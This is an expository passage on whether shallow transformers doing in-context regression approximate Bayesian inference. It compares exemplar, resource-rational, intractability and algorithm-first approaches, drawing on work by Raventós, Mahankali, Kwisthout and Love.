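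The two proposals suggest different things to look for in a transformer with few layers. Each update in a particle filter depends on the previous one, so a network would need more layers for longer prompts unless it found a shortcut. An exemplar model can compare a new case with all its stored cases at once. It also computes an average with weights that sum to one, as softmax attention does, so it is the more natural candidate for a shallow network.

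The experiment by Raventós and colleagues already tests one version of the exemplar proposal. Their memorising predictor is an exemplar model, because its stored tasks are a random sample from the Gaussian distribution and it weights them by likelihood. With enough tasks it approximates ridge regression, but the number it needs rises steeply with the number of inputs. With about a million tasks, the memorising predictor moved further from ridge regression as the number of inputs rose from 8 to 16 to 32, while the transformers stayed close to it. So above the threshold, the transformers weren't approximating ridge regression by storing their training tasks and averaging over them.

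### The best use of limited resources

Resource-rational analysis goes further and treats the choice of approximation as an optimisation problem. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman set it out in a 2015 article whose subtitle places it "between the computational and the algorithmic" levels, and Lieder and Griffiths developed it further in 2020. The theorist specifies the problem, the procedures the system could use and the resources each one uses. The predicted procedure is the one with the greatest expected benefit after subtracting a penalty for those resources.

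For example, the gradient descent on the penalised loss described earlier reaches 0.8, 1.12, 1.248 and 1.299 in its first four steps, approaching 1.333. Suppose the learner should minimise the squared distance from 1.333 plus 0.01 for each step taken. The totals after one to four steps are 0.294, 0.066, 0.037 and 0.041, so it should stop after three. If each step adds 0.05 instead, it should stop after two. A theorist who can freely choose the amount added per step can therefore explain stopping after almost any number of steps, so the complaint about flexible assumptions applies here too.

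A transformer's depth is easier to measure than the effort human thought takes, because anyone with access to the model can count its layers. Applying resource-rational analysis to a network of limited depth means finding the procedure with the lowest expected loss among those the network can carry out. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma proved that, for one layer of linear attention on linear regression data, this procedure is a single step of gradient descent. This result specifies both the function and the procedure, so it belongs to more than one of Marr's levels.

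Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, doubts that either proposal would show that people are rational. He thinks it is "simply mistaken" to say that the mind approximates Bayesian rationality, on a reasonable understanding of approximation, and describes the appeal to limited resources as a retreat. His doubt matters less to someone who only wants to predict behaviour, but anyone who calls a network Bayesian should say how closely it has to approximate Bayesian inference.

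### Problems that are too hard to approximate

A fast approximation may not be available. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, cites proofs from computer science that even finding an approximate answer is intractable for many Bayesian problems. This means roughly that the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. With 30 yes-or-no variables there are about a billion combinations to consider, and with 60 about a billion billion. The paper was a response to psychologists who accepted that exact Bayesian inference takes too long for a human brain but assumed that an approximation would be fast enough.

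The proofs apply to unrestricted problems, and many restricted problems are easy. For example, in a hidden Markov model with three states, a sequence of 100 tokens allows $3^{100}$ paths through the states, but an observer needs to update only three probabilities at each token. Ridge regression also has an exact formula. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) notes that researchers know which restrictions make exact inference tractable, such as limits on how densely the variables depend on one another, but know less about which ones make approximate inference tractable.

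If this objection is right, someone studying a shallow transformer should check that the network can approximate the posterior predictive before claiming that it does. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and its work per token grows only modestly with the length of the prompt, so it can't carry out a calculation that grows exponentially. If the latent tasks make inference intractable, the transformer must do badly on some prompts, and the theorist has to restrict the Bayesian claim to the prompts it can handle. A limit on how the model can compute therefore changes the theory of what it computes.

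### Starting from the algorithm

Bradley Love, who had criticised Bayesian psychology with Matt Jones, argued in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain* (2015) that all attempts to work down from the computational level start in the wrong place. He argued that a theory of the ideal solution has too few constraints, so any approximation to it inherits the theorist's arbitrary choices. He also argued that people fall short of the ideal for many reasons besides limited capacity. In some tasks, more capacity makes people do worse, and the number of samples each person draws is unlikely to explain the differences between children and adults, or between healthy people and patients.

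One of Love's studies, with Sakamoto and Jones, gives an example of such a shortfall. It modelled how people learn the average and variability of a category, using a learner that corrects its estimates after each error. Suppose such a learner moves halfway towards each new item. After three items of length 10 and one of length 20, its estimate is 15, although the average is 12.5. To get the average right, it would only need to keep a count of the items, so the error comes more from the learning rule than from a shortage of memory.

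Love suspected that Marr's levels might have become "self-imposed barriers to investigation". He recommended starting with a model of the algorithm and testing it against the levels above and below. For the level below, researchers can compare the model's internal states with brain activity. In a study he describes, two models of how people store categories, one using individual examples and the other a single typical case, predicted people's choices equally well. Changes in people's brain activity better matched the internal states of the model that used individual examples. For the level above, researchers can ask which ideal solution the algorithm resembles and where it differs.

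For a transformer of limited depth, researchers would start with a definite procedure, such as a few steps of gradient descent or Newton's method, and compare its intermediate results with the activations at each layer. They can read every activation in a transformer, whereas no brain scanner can record every neuron. After finding a procedure that fits, they would ask which prior, if any, makes its answers Bayesian.

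Love's first reason seems weaker for small transformers than for people, because the experimenter chooses the pretraining distribution. But knowing that distribution exactly wasn't enough to predict which prior Raventós and colleagues' transformers would appear to have. Love's second reason applies fully. Weight decay, the learning rate schedule and the fourth-order statistics of the tasks all affected whether or when a network memorised, and none of them is a limit on the network's size.

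Starting from the algorithm also has drawbacks. Knowing every step a transformer takes to perform ridge regression would not explain why the penalty is 0.25, because the penalty depends on the noise and the distribution of tasks. And if Hagiwara's small networks are typical, a researcher who starts from the algorithm may have to start over for each network.
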